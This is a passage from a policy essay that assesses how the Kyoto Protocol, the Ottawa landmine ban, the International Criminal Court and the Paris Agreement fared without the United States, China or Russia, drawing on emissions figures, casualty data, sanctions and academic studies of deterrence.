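In the same month, governments meeting in Doha agreed to amend the protocol to add a second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets. The members that accepted them, mainly the European Union, Australia, Norway and Switzerland, produced only about 15 percent of world emissions. Governments ratified the amendment so slowly that it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

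As a group, the remaining members met their commitments. According to *Kyoto protocol was not failure* (2025), an assessment by the campaign group AirClim, their emissions averaged 74.2 percent of the baseline, against a limit of 81.1 percent. The European Union, with Britain and Iceland, averaged 71.8 percent against a limit of 80. Switzerland and Norway exceeded their limits of roughly 84 percent, averaging about 89 and 101 percent respectively.

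Governments also dealt with some of the hot air, the surplus allowances left over from the first period. According to the European Commission, they limited how many of these a country could carry over, and the potential buyers declared that they would not buy them. These rules were stricter than those of 2001, when the members had needed Russia and Japan to ratify. But states that choose new targets after others have dropped out are likely to be the ones that meant to cut emissions anyway, so their good record isn't strong evidence that the protocol made them cut emissions.

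### Absence or design?

The American refusal harmed the protocol. It removed a target that would have required the United States to cut emissions or buy allowances totaling about 1 billion tons a year. It also gave Russia and Japan the leverage to weaken their own targets, and gave Canada a respectable reason to leave.

The absence of the United States can explain only a small part of the rise in world emissions. Between 1990 and 2012, yearly CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 12 billion tons, of which China added about 7 billion. If the United States had met its Kyoto target entirely through cuts at home, it would have offset about a twelfth of the rise. Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined effort, so a treaty that left the fastest-growing emitters without limits could slow the increase but not stop it, whether or not the United States belonged. The hot air and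 the weak penalty were also design faults. Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, whom Almer and Winkler quote, blamed the negotiators for copying treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons, and called the result "always the wrong tool for the nature of the job".

The effects of the protocol's design are hard to separate completely from those of the United States' absence, because the United States gave the exemption of developing countries as a main reason for refusing to ratify. A treaty with limits on China might have satisfied the Senate, but China would not have signed it. In 1997 no agreement with binding national caps was likely to include both countries, so negotiators were in effect choosing which one to leave without a limit.

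The argument for blaming the United States is stronger for the years after 2012. It may be true that Kyoto's first targets were small because governments meant them as a beginning, and that the industrial states could hardly ask China to accept a cap while the richest of them refused one. Yet China still rejected binding limits at the Copenhagen conference in 2009, when the American government wanted an agreement. American membership from the start might have changed China's position, but there is little reason to expect that it would have.

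Kyoto's institutions have lasted better than its targets. Its members had to report emissions every year by common methods, submit to outside review and track every allowance in a registry. Governments kept much of this reporting system in the Paris Agreement, which lets each state choose its own target. The European Union started its carbon market in 2005 to help meet its Kyoto commitment. In *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimate that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tons, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016, even though allowances were cheap for much of that time.

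China hosted more Clean Development Mechanism projects than any other country, which also gave its firms and officials years of practice in measuring and selling emission cuts. China opened a national carbon market in 2021.

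## The landmine ban without the United States, China and Russia

Kyoto's entry-into-force threshold gave Russia a veto once the United States had refused to ratify. The governments that wrote the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines made sure that no state would have such a veto. The treaty, known as the Ottawa Convention or the Mine Ban Treaty, now binds 162 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The United States, China and Russia have never joined. No member left for more than twenty-five years, but five did between December 2025 and February 2026.

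### The Ottawa process

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and it can stay live for decades after the fighting ends. In 1992 Human Rights Watch and five other groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which sought a complete ban. Governments first addressed the problem under a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only on restrictions, such as requiring anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves after a set time. The United States accepted these restrictions and still treats them as its legal standard.

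Canada invited governments that favored a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October, and about fifty took part. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised them by inviting every country to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. A core group including Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Switzerland and South Africa ran the talks outside the United Nations. Austria wrote the first draft, and campaigners sat in the meetings with the diplomats.

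Two procedural rules made the treaty hard to weaken. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no single state could block the text.

The United States joined the talks late and brought several demands to Oslo. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep anti-tank systems that include anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines, and to have a right to withdraw from the treaty in wartime. It also asked that either some duties be delayed for nine years or the treaty not take effect until all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had ratified it, which would have given China and Russia a veto. The other governments refused, the United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty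 on 18 September. In December, 122 countries signed it.

Letting the United States join with an exception for Korea alone would probably have led to requests for many more exceptions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 six other non-members, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, told the UN General Assembly that their own special security needs kept them out of the treaty.

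### What members promise

Members promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They may keep a few mines for training. The ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, or devices that a soldier sets off by remote command.

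States cannot attach reservations to the treaty. They can leave on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over.

The treaty needed ratification by any forty states, and it took effect on 1 March 1999, about five months after the fortieth ratified it. If the threshold had been based on shares of the world's landmines, as Kyoto's was on shares of emissions, China and Russia together could probably have kept the treaty from taking effect.

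The landmine treaty has no penalties for members that break its rules. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers near the border with Cambodia, also a member. Cambodia denied laying them and sent its reply in October, after the two armies had fought for four days.

### Bower's theory of influence on non-members

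A ban of this kind binds only its members, but it may also affect how other states behave. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the international relations scholar Adam Bower explains that states outside a treaty belong to the same international society as its members and care to some degree about their standing in it. When a large majority accepts a clear legal rule, governments and campaigners start to judge every state by it, and a non-member that breaks it has to justify itself. If the non-member pleads special circumstances, it concedes that the rule is generally right, which strengthens the rule. In time it may also change its conduct to avoid criticism, without ever accepting a legal duty.

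Bower draws his evidence from what non-members did and said after 1997. Many stopped exporting mines, some stopped making them, and few governments kept laying them. Non-members also tended to praise the treaty's humanitarian purpose while explaining why they could not join. Bower applies the same theory to the International Criminal Court.

The yearly General Assembly resolution in support of the treaty fits this account quite well. It passed with 142 votes in favor and 18 abstentions in 1997, and with 173 in favor and 14 abstentions in 2024. China usually votes for it. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after several years of voting for the resolution. However, a vote commits a government to almost nothing. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all voted for the resolution regularly before leaving the treaty. Russia, which had abstained for decades, voted against it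 in 2024.

### Stocks, producers, trade and casualties

The destruction of stockpiles is the treaty's clearest result. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and Human Rights Watch counts 157 members that report having no stockpiles. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks, years after their deadlines.

Russia holds about 26.5 million mines, China fewer than 5 million and the United States 3 million, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its estimate for all countries outside the treaty fell from about 160 million in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million in 2025. The fall is weaker support for Bower than it appears, because much of it may be a correction to one figure. The campaign once put China's stock at 110 million. China gave the far lower number in 2014 without making clear how it had counted, so it is hard to know how many of the missing mines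 it destroyed and how many never existed.

Production also shrank. Thirty-six of the 51 countries known to have made anti-personnel mines had joined the treaty by 2025, and the campaign listed twelve countries as current or potential producers, a number that rose to fifteen in the 2026 edition. Five of the fifteen, India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea, seem to be making or developing mines.

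Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. At least nine non-members, including the United States, China and Russia, formally suspended exports at some point. Between 1999 and late 2024, the campaign did not conclusively document any transfers between states. The wider movement against mines deserves some of the credit, since the United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty.

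The casualty figures are less encouraging. The campaign's count, which includes people hurt by improvised mines and unexploded shells, fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Wars in the Middle East and Afghanistan then pushed it above 8,000 in 2016. It fell again, from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), but by 2025 it had risen to 6,929.

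Just over half of the people killed or injured in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria had 1,602, up more than 50 percent, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government.

Armed groups cause much of the harm, and they cannot join a treaty between states. The mines they improvise injured or killed 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, which the treaty was chiefly meant to eliminate, tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

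The yearly totals follow the course of wars so closely that nobody can tell from them alone how many lives the treaty has saved. A fair estimate would require knowing how many mines armies would have laid without the treaty, which nobody knows.

### American policy as a test

The United States is a good test of Bower's theory because its legal obligations hardly changed while its landmine policy changed repeatedly. The Lieber Institute's *Déjà Vu* points out that each administration since Bill Clinton's has changed that policy.

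In 2014 Barack Obama's government announced that the United States would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines and would use them only in Korea. It also promised not to help other countries do what the treaty forbids, except in Korea, according to the Stimson Center. In January 2020 Donald Trump's government dropped these limits. Commanders could use mines anywhere "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", provided the mines would destroy or deactivate themselves. Joe Biden's government brought back the Obama rules in June 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022) reports that the government said it was aligning American policy outside Korea with key provisions of the Ottawa Convention. The United States was judging its own policy by a treaty it had refused to join, much as Bower's theory predicts.

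The policy lasted less than two and a half years. On 20 November 2024 the same administration announced that it would give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had asked for them, and on 2 December it announced a second delivery. The transfers broke the American promise not to transfer mines or help others to use them. Ukraine also broke the treaty, which bars members from acquiring mines. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the deliveries went ahead.

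Trump's second administration went further. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025), its name for the Defense Department, canceled Biden's policy and removed all geographic limits on using mines. Senior regional commanders can now approve their use, and the armed forces may scrap only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. The department also ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. It kept the older American rule against mines that stay live indefinitely, so every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. The memo refers to the weaker UN restrictions of 1996 but not to the Ottawa Convention.

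American forces may since have used such mines. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs from near Shiraz appeared to show mines from the Gator system, an American air-dropped dispenser that can scatter both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Those pictured seem to have been anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026). An analyst quoted there noted that anti-personnel mines might also have been present but not found. The campaign's 2026 report lists the United States only as a possible user, and the White House has declined to comment.

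American forces last used anti-personnel mines in 2002, in Afghanistan, unless they have since dropped them on Iran. That is a long time for a state to refrain without any duty to do so, even when official policy allowed their use. Bower would credit the stigma that the treaty created. American commanders may also have had little need for mines in the wars they fought, and the evidence cannot fully separate the two explanations. The changes of policy suggest that the treaty's standard influenced presidents who already wanted to meet it and did little to restrain the others. Biden adopted the standard but gave it up when an ally at war asked for mines.

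### Was the ban easy because mines mattered little?

Skeptics argue that the ban spread because anti-personnel mines had become a minor weapon, so great powers could tolerate the treaty and most members gave up nothing they needed. This argument has considerable support. By 2025, 67 of the 166 members had confirmed that they had never owned a stockpile. Many of the Western European states that destroyed large stockpiles had no hostile army on their borders after the Cold War.

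Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the argument. Russian forces have laid mines extensively there, including new types that they scatter by rocket or drop from drones. On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to do the same. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. These departures reduced the treaty's membership from 166 to 161. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162.

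Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and five of them left the landmine treaty. Norway, the sixth, stayed in and criticized the withdrawals. No country outside the region followed. This supports the skeptics, because the countries that left were those with the most reason to expect they might need mines.

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had doubted that they needed landmines. Latvia's military advised against withdrawal after a review in January 2024, and its commander said that more modern weapons could achieve the same effect or better. In December 2024 the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, thinks governments wanted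 to show their people that they were doing something.

That may explain part of the decision, but the orders that followed are too large to be only for show. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, about five times the current US stockpile, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also suggested exporting mines to allies, which would also weaken the ban on trade.

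Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty while it was at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. It argued that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. The campaign to ban landmines rejects this argument because the treaty has no provision for suspension and was written to apply in wartime. Ukraine has produced and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones. It has been condemned but not penalised, and other members would find it hard to punish an invaded country for using a weapon that the invader uses on a larger scale.

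Russia is therefore a pivotal state for the treaty in one region. Its refusal to join did not stop Mozambique or Peru from giving up mines, because neither expected to fight Russia. The treaty required Russia's neighbors to give up mines while Russia kept its own, and when the danger grew, most of them decided that this was too risky. The United States and China have had no comparable effect on their neighbors. Canada and Mexico had no reason to mine the American border, and the sea separates Japan from China.

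### Why most members stayed

Compliance helped most members regardless of what the great powers did. A mine in a Croatian field endangers people in Croatia, and removing it makes the field safe to farm even if Russia keeps 26.5 million others in storage. Clearing land also doesn't shift mine use to countries outside the treaty.

Since 1999, thirty-two members have cleared all the mined areas they knew of. Oman finished in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. In 2024, members declared about 1,115 square kilometers safe and destroyed at least 105,640 mines. They declared about 80 percent of that land safe without digging, after officials reviewed records and questioned local people. This is still useful because farmers avoid land they only suspect is mined.

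Countries would have cleared some of this land without a treaty, as several did before 1997. The treaty added deadlines, yearly public reports and a right to ask other members for help. The deadlines have been weak. In 2025, 32 members still had land to clear, and 26 of them had been working at it for twenty years or more.

American money mattered more to the landmine ban than the great powers' absence from it. The United States was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and aid for victims in 2024, along with Germany and the European Union. In 2025 it froze its funding for the whole field, a researcher for the campaign told UN News (2025). Total spending on clearance held steady that year, but the freeze disrupted programs around the world, and the treaty's members declared less land safe than in 2024.

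## The International Criminal Court without the United States, China and Russia

The landmine treaty places no obligations on states that refuse to join it, but the International Criminal Court can prosecute such states' citizens for atrocities committed in a member state. The United States has fought the Court mainly over this power.

A conference in Rome adopted the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference kept no record of how each state voted, but the United States, China and Israel said that they had voted against. President Clinton signed the treaty on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, and the Bush administration renounced the signature in May 2002. Russia signed in 2000 but never ratified, and it renounced its signature in 2016, after the Court's prosecutor described Russia's presence in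 Crimea as an occupation. The treaty needed ratification by any sixty states, so it could take effect without the United States, China or Russia, and it came into force on 1 July 2002.

### Jurisdiction over citizens of absent states

Article 12 gives the Court jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's citizen. A Russian officer who commits a war crime in Ukraine can therefore face charges even though Russia never joined. A state outside the Court can also accept its jurisdiction over particular events, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015, about ten years before it became a member.

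The American delegation in Rome wanted the Court to need the consent of the accused's government before trying a case. On the last day, delegates voted 113 to 17 not to consider that change. The United States objects that a treaty cannot bind states that reject it. Madeline Morris, an American law professor, developed this objection in a 2001 article. She argued that a state may try foreigners itself, but that when it hands them to an international court, the trial can become a dispute between governments in which the foreigner's state has no say. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, replied in 2003 that states have long passed criminal jurisdiction to each other and to international courts without asking the accused's government. States routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their soil, and EU law applies on a similar basis to foreign AI developers that sell in the EU.

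Akande's argument seems the stronger one for an ordinary soldier, because the Statute places duties on the soldier but not on the soldier's government. It is weaker for a serving head of state, who normally has immunity from foreign courts. Members can waive their own leaders' immunity, but it is less clear that they can waive anyone else's. The Court's appeals judges ruled in 2019 that no such immunity applies before an international court, but many lawyers still disagree.

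The Statute also limits this reach. The Court may take a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely, so a government can keep its citizens from being tried there by investigating them properly at home. When members defined the crime of aggression in 2010, they exempted citizens of non-member states from prosecution for it. The warrant for Vladimir Putin therefore concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children, not the invasion itself.

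Under Article 13, a member can refer a situation to the Court, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation. Article 12 doesn't apply in that case, so the Court can act even if the alleged crimes took place outside any member's territory and the accused isn't a national of a member.

### Evidence, arrest and money

Even when the court has jurisdiction, its prosecutors can seldom search a building or compel a witness to testify without the help of the government concerned. In December 2014 they dropped charges against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Kenya was a member of the court and had a legal duty to help, but prosecutors said that its government had withheld records and that several witnesses had changed their stories or refused to testify.

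A state outside the Court has no general duty to cooperate with it. Afghanistan joined in 2003, which gave the Court jurisdiction over alleged torture by American personnel there. In April 2019 judges refused to authorize an investigation, partly because they expected too little cooperation for it to succeed. Appeals judges overruled them in March 2020, but in 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, chose to focus on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. Shafaq News' *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Court has since "deprioritized" the American part of the inquiry.

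Next, a government has to arrest the suspect, because the Court has no police force and cannot hold a trial unless the accused is present. One willing government is enough, but suspects who are still in power can avoid countries that might arrest them.

The Court's members fund it, and so far they have paid fairly reliably. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026), the Court had received about 94 percent of the year's contributions by 30 April 2026 and had 118.4 million euros in its main fund.

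### Duterte's surrender and the warrants that members ignored

The case of Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, shows how quickly the Court can take custody of a suspect when a government cooperates. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes against humanity in his campaign against drug users and dealers. According to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026), judges issued a secret warrant on 7 March 2025, and the Court received him on 12 March. Philippine police had arrested him at Manila airport on 11 March and put him on a plane that night. AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November 2026.

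Duterte had tried to prevent this by taking the Philippines out of the Court. He gave notice in March 2018, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, but the Court kept its jurisdiction over the period when the country was a member. The charges cover November 2011 to March 2019, which falls within that period, according to MindaNews' *Duterte's trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026* (2026).

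The arrest was due in large part to Philippine politics. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had been allied with the Duterte family, and his government had said it would not help the Court. By early 2025 the alliance had collapsed, and the lower house had impeached Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice president. The government then presented the arrest as a duty to Interpol, the international police organization. Duterte was also out of office, and no great power was protecting him.

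Members have been less likely to hand over suspects with more power. Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, visited Chad, Kenya, South Africa, Jordan and several other members after judges issued a warrant for him in 2009, and none arrested him. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024, and its government pointed out that the country imported 95 percent of its petroleum products from its neighbors. Tajikistan received him in October 2025 and again in November 2026. Hungary received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025. In January 2025 Italy arrested a Libyan police commander whom the Court wanted, released him two days later on procedural grounds and flew him home on a government aircraft.

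When a member ignores a warrant, judges can declare that it has broken its obligations and refer the matter to the Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members. They did this to Hungary in July 2025 and to Tajikistan in March 2026. The Statute gives the Assembly no power to fine a member, so the main penalty is embarrassment.

A warrant has some effect even without an arrest. In August 2023 Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, whose government would have had a legal duty to arrest him. But such a warrant only restricts a leader's travel and does not bring him to trial. HeadTopics' *Rodrigo Duterte trial opens at ICC over 85 murders in drug war* (2026) lists four serving national leaders under warrant, including Putin and Netanyahu, none of whom is in custody.

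### Darfur and Libya

The absent great powers have also used the Court. In March 2005 the Security Council voted 11 to none to refer the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the Court. Sudan was not a member, so only the Council could give the Court jurisdiction there. Russia voted in favor, while the United States and China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. The American government had wanted a separate tribunal in Tanzania but gave way when other governments insisted on using the existing court. In February 2011 all three powers voted to refer Libya, and the resolution passed unanimously.

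Both resolutions protected the United States, China and Russia, which had helped to impose the Court on Sudan and Libya without accepting it themselves. If citizens of these three states served in a mission that the Council or the African Union had authorized in Sudan or Libya, only their home courts could try them for crimes connected with it. Under the resolutions, the Court's members bore the costs and the United Nations paid nothing. The resolutions required only Sudan and Libya to cooperate and merely urged other states to do so.

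The Council then did little to enforce the warrants. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because nobody was arresting the suspects. Sudan has held Bashir since the army overthrew him in 2019 but has not handed him over to the Court. The only conviction from Darfur came in October 2025, against Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader who had given himself up in the Central African Republic. In Libya, opponents killed Muammar Gaddafi four months after the Court issued a warrant for him.

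The UN Security Council has never referred a situation to the court against the wishes of a permanent member. In May 2014, thirteen of its fifteen members voted to refer Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

Adam Bower's theory of how treaties influence non-members fitted the landmine ban fairly well, but he finds a more uneven pattern with the Court. Non-members have increasingly accepted that individuals should answer for atrocities, while rejecting the Court's power over their own citizens. The United States behaved this way for about two decades. In 2002 Congress authorized the president to use all necessary means to free any American the Court detained, and the Bush government pressed other states to promise never to hand Americans over to it. Around a hundred signed such agreements. Yet American officials later helped transfer two African suspects to The Hague, and according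 to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026), the Biden government shared evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine in 2023.

Selective use of this kind spread the rule that officials can be tried for atrocities, but it probably also weakened the Court's claim to apply that rule impartially. When Venezuela gave notice of withdrawal in July 2026, its foreign minister accused the Court of "demonstrated geographic bias" (Gamba, 2026, *Venezuela notifies UN of start of permanent withdrawal from International Criminal Court*). Venezuela's government has an interest in making this accusation, since the Court has been investigating the country since 2021. But the complaint has some basis. Excluding one conviction overturned on appeal, the Court had convicted nine people of atrocities by the end of 2025, and all nine came from five African countries.

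### Does the Court deter atrocities?

The Court could be worth having even with few convictions if it makes governments and rebels kill fewer civilians. Researchers have looked for such an effect, with mixed results.

*Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) examines why any government at risk of prosecution would join the court. It compares how soon states ratified the Statute, according to whether they had recently had a civil war and how well their own institutions could hold leaders to account. Peaceful states with strong institutions, which risked little, joined readily. So did states with recent civil wars and weak institutions. The paper argues that joining gave these states a way to make a promise of restraint believable, since no court at home could punish them for breaking it. Among them, ratification tended to go together with pauses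 in fighting and steps toward peace.

Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin (2013) challenged the first part of this account in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*. They found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, and that non-democracies with weak courts and a history of political violence tended to stay out. If they are right, many members would have behaved well anyway, a difficulty that also affects studies of Kyoto's targets.

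In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Simmons tested whether governments and rebel groups deliberately killed fewer civilians once a state had ratified the Court's treaty or the prosecutor had begun to investigate. They used yearly counts from 1989, well before the Court existed, to 2011, and allowed for other causes of violence. Governments of member states killed fewer civilians, and investigations were associated with further reductions. The effect on rebels was weaker and appeared mainly in groups that wanted recognition, such as those seeking their own state. Jo and Simmons think fear of trial explains part of these reductions, and fear of losing support at home and abroad explains the rest.

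This is the best evidence in the Court's favor, although it may partly reflect which governments chose to join. It also comes from civil wars, so it is weak evidence of how the Court affects great powers. The Court had jurisdiction over Russian commanders' actions in Ukraine for years before the full-scale invasion of 2022, and that did not noticeably restrain them.

The threat of prosecution may also prolong wars. In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), Alyssa Prorok studied every pairing of a government and a rebel group at war between 2002 and 2013. She found that wars tended to last longer when the Court became involved and the leaders faced little risk of punishment at home, presumably because they could avoid trial in The Hague by continuing to fight. This is compatible with Jo and Simmons's finding, since a leader might order fewer killings and still refuse to make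 peace. Together, the studies make it likely that the Court has a modest deterrent effect on some governments, but they don't establish its size.

### Dependence on American banks and software

The United States can also hurt the Court without being a member, because the Court has relied on American companies for its daily work. After sanctioning individual judges and prosecutors, the American government extended its sanctions to the whole Court on 9 October 2026. The Court was still receiving contributions, but it had difficulty finding firms willing to hold and transfer the money and run its computers.

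The Court's registrar, who manages its administration, said that 92 percent of its judicial processes depended directly or indirectly on American firms or firms with American links, according to ABC Color's *Los países afrontan en La Haya el dilema* (2026). The figure comes from an internal assessment and probably counts minor as well as serious dependence. Companies outside the United States are also cautious. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that a European bank that serves the Court could lose access to the American banking system.

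The Court has found software easier to replace than banking. It has replaced Microsoft's office programs with open-source software, which no supplier can withdraw because anyone may use and modify its code. It has also ended a contract with a French insurer and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Diplomats have discussed whether the European Central Bank could handle the Court's funds, and the Court has asked the European Union to apply its blocking statute, which forbids European firms to obey certain foreign sanctions. UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions* (2026) reports that Japan, the largest contributor, agreed to pay early its 2027 share, which covers nearly two months of spending.

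American licenses allow many routine transactions, including members' contributions, salaries and rent, until 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). For now, the Court relies partly on permission from the US government, which says it wants to dismantle the Court, to pay its staff. The Court's founders made sure that no great power could veto the treaty, but they did not foresee that one might cut off the Court's payments.

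### Withdrawals

Only two states have ever left the Court, Burundi in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary nearly became the third. Viktor Orbán's government announced the country's withdrawal during Netanyahu's visit in April 2025, and it was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, but a new government under Péter Magyar revoked the notice on 29 May. South Africa and Gambia also revoked their notices in 2017, before they took effect.

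Seven more states gave notice of withdrawal in 2026. Niger did so on 18 June and Burkina Faso and Mali on 24 June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026). Venezuela and Chad followed in July, and Naoero (formerly Nauru) also gave notice. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November, the day Putin arrived for his second visit, according to Meduza's *On day of Putin's visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026). Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so all seven were still among the Court's 125 members at the end of November, and the first could leave in June 2027.

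The United States has been urging members to leave, but Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) cautions that not all the withdrawals result from American pressure. The armies that rule Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali are accused of mass killings and had their own reasons to leave. Tajikistan had to choose between the Court and Russia. Some of the damage also came from inside the Court. In July 2026 the Assembly removed the prosecutor, Khan, for serious misconduct.

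Even if all seven leave, 118 states will remain. Many of them benefit from membership even without the great powers, because it gives the Court jurisdiction over foreign soldiers who commit crimes on their soil. Armenia joined in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025, each after fighting a stronger neighbor outside the Court. The Court has so far survived without the great powers, and so has the standard that a president can stand trial for atrocities. It has not managed to treat people from weaker and more powerful states equally. It has tried a former president of the Philippines, but it has no realistic way to arrest a serving president of Russia, and it set aside its inquiry into American personnel before charging anyone.

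The American government now wants members to write this inequality into the treaty by giving up the Court's jurisdiction over citizens of states that have not joined. The Netherlands, which hosts the Court, has reportedly discussed such limits with American officials, though the Dutch government says it has put no concrete proposal to the Assembly. The amendment rules make a quick concession almost impossible. Two-thirds of the members would have to adopt the change, which could happen in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the American licenses expire. Seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of the present 125, would then have to ratify it.

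## The Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew

Unlike the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, the Paris Agreement started with the United States as a member. The American government helped negotiate the agreement in 2015, joined in 2016, and left only after it was in operation, first in November 2020 and again in January 2026. Paris is therefore good evidence that a working agreement can survive the departure of a large member, but much weaker evidence that governments could have created the agreement without the United States.

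The agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member sets its own pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", and must submit a new one every five years. Members must report on their progress but have no legal duty to meet their pledges.

### An agreement written so that the United States could join

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' climate targets. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, call the announcement an important catalyst for the Paris deal a year later. The agreement had no binding commitments on emission cuts or finance, so a president could accept it without asking the Senate, according to the Australian National University's summary *US Proofing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2016).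 On the last day in Paris, American officials had one sentence about rich countries' targets changed from "shall" to "should", because a binding duty might have required a Senate vote.

In *US-proofing the Paris Climate Agreement*, Kemp (2017) warned that a later president or a hostile Congress could easily reverse a decision to join in this way.

The members still have the weak obligations they accepted partly for the sake of the United States. The Senate was not the only reason for these weak terms, since China and India did not want binding caps either. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* points out that the core of the agreement closely resembles the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which many governments rejected at the time.

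### The threshold without the two largest emitters

To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of world emissions. By the end of August 2016, 23 countries had ratified it, but they produced only 1.1 percent, according to Enerdata's *China and the US ratify Paris agreement on climate change*. WRI's *US and China Join Paris Agreement* describes the ceremony in Hangzhou on 3 September at which the United States and China joined. Together they produced 38 percent. India and the European Union followed in early October, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after governments adopted it.

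UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists the official shares of greenhouse gas emissions as 17.89 percent for the United States, 20.09 for China, 12.08 for the European Union and 7.53 for Russia. These figures show what would have happened if the United States, China or both had refused to join at the start.

| Absent from the start | Share left (%) | Margin above 55% | A further refusal that would have blocked the treaty |
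|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.11 | 27.11 | China and Russia together (27.62) |
| China | 79.91 | 24.91 | United States and Russia together (25.42) |
| Both | 62.02 | 7.02 | Russia alone (7.53) |

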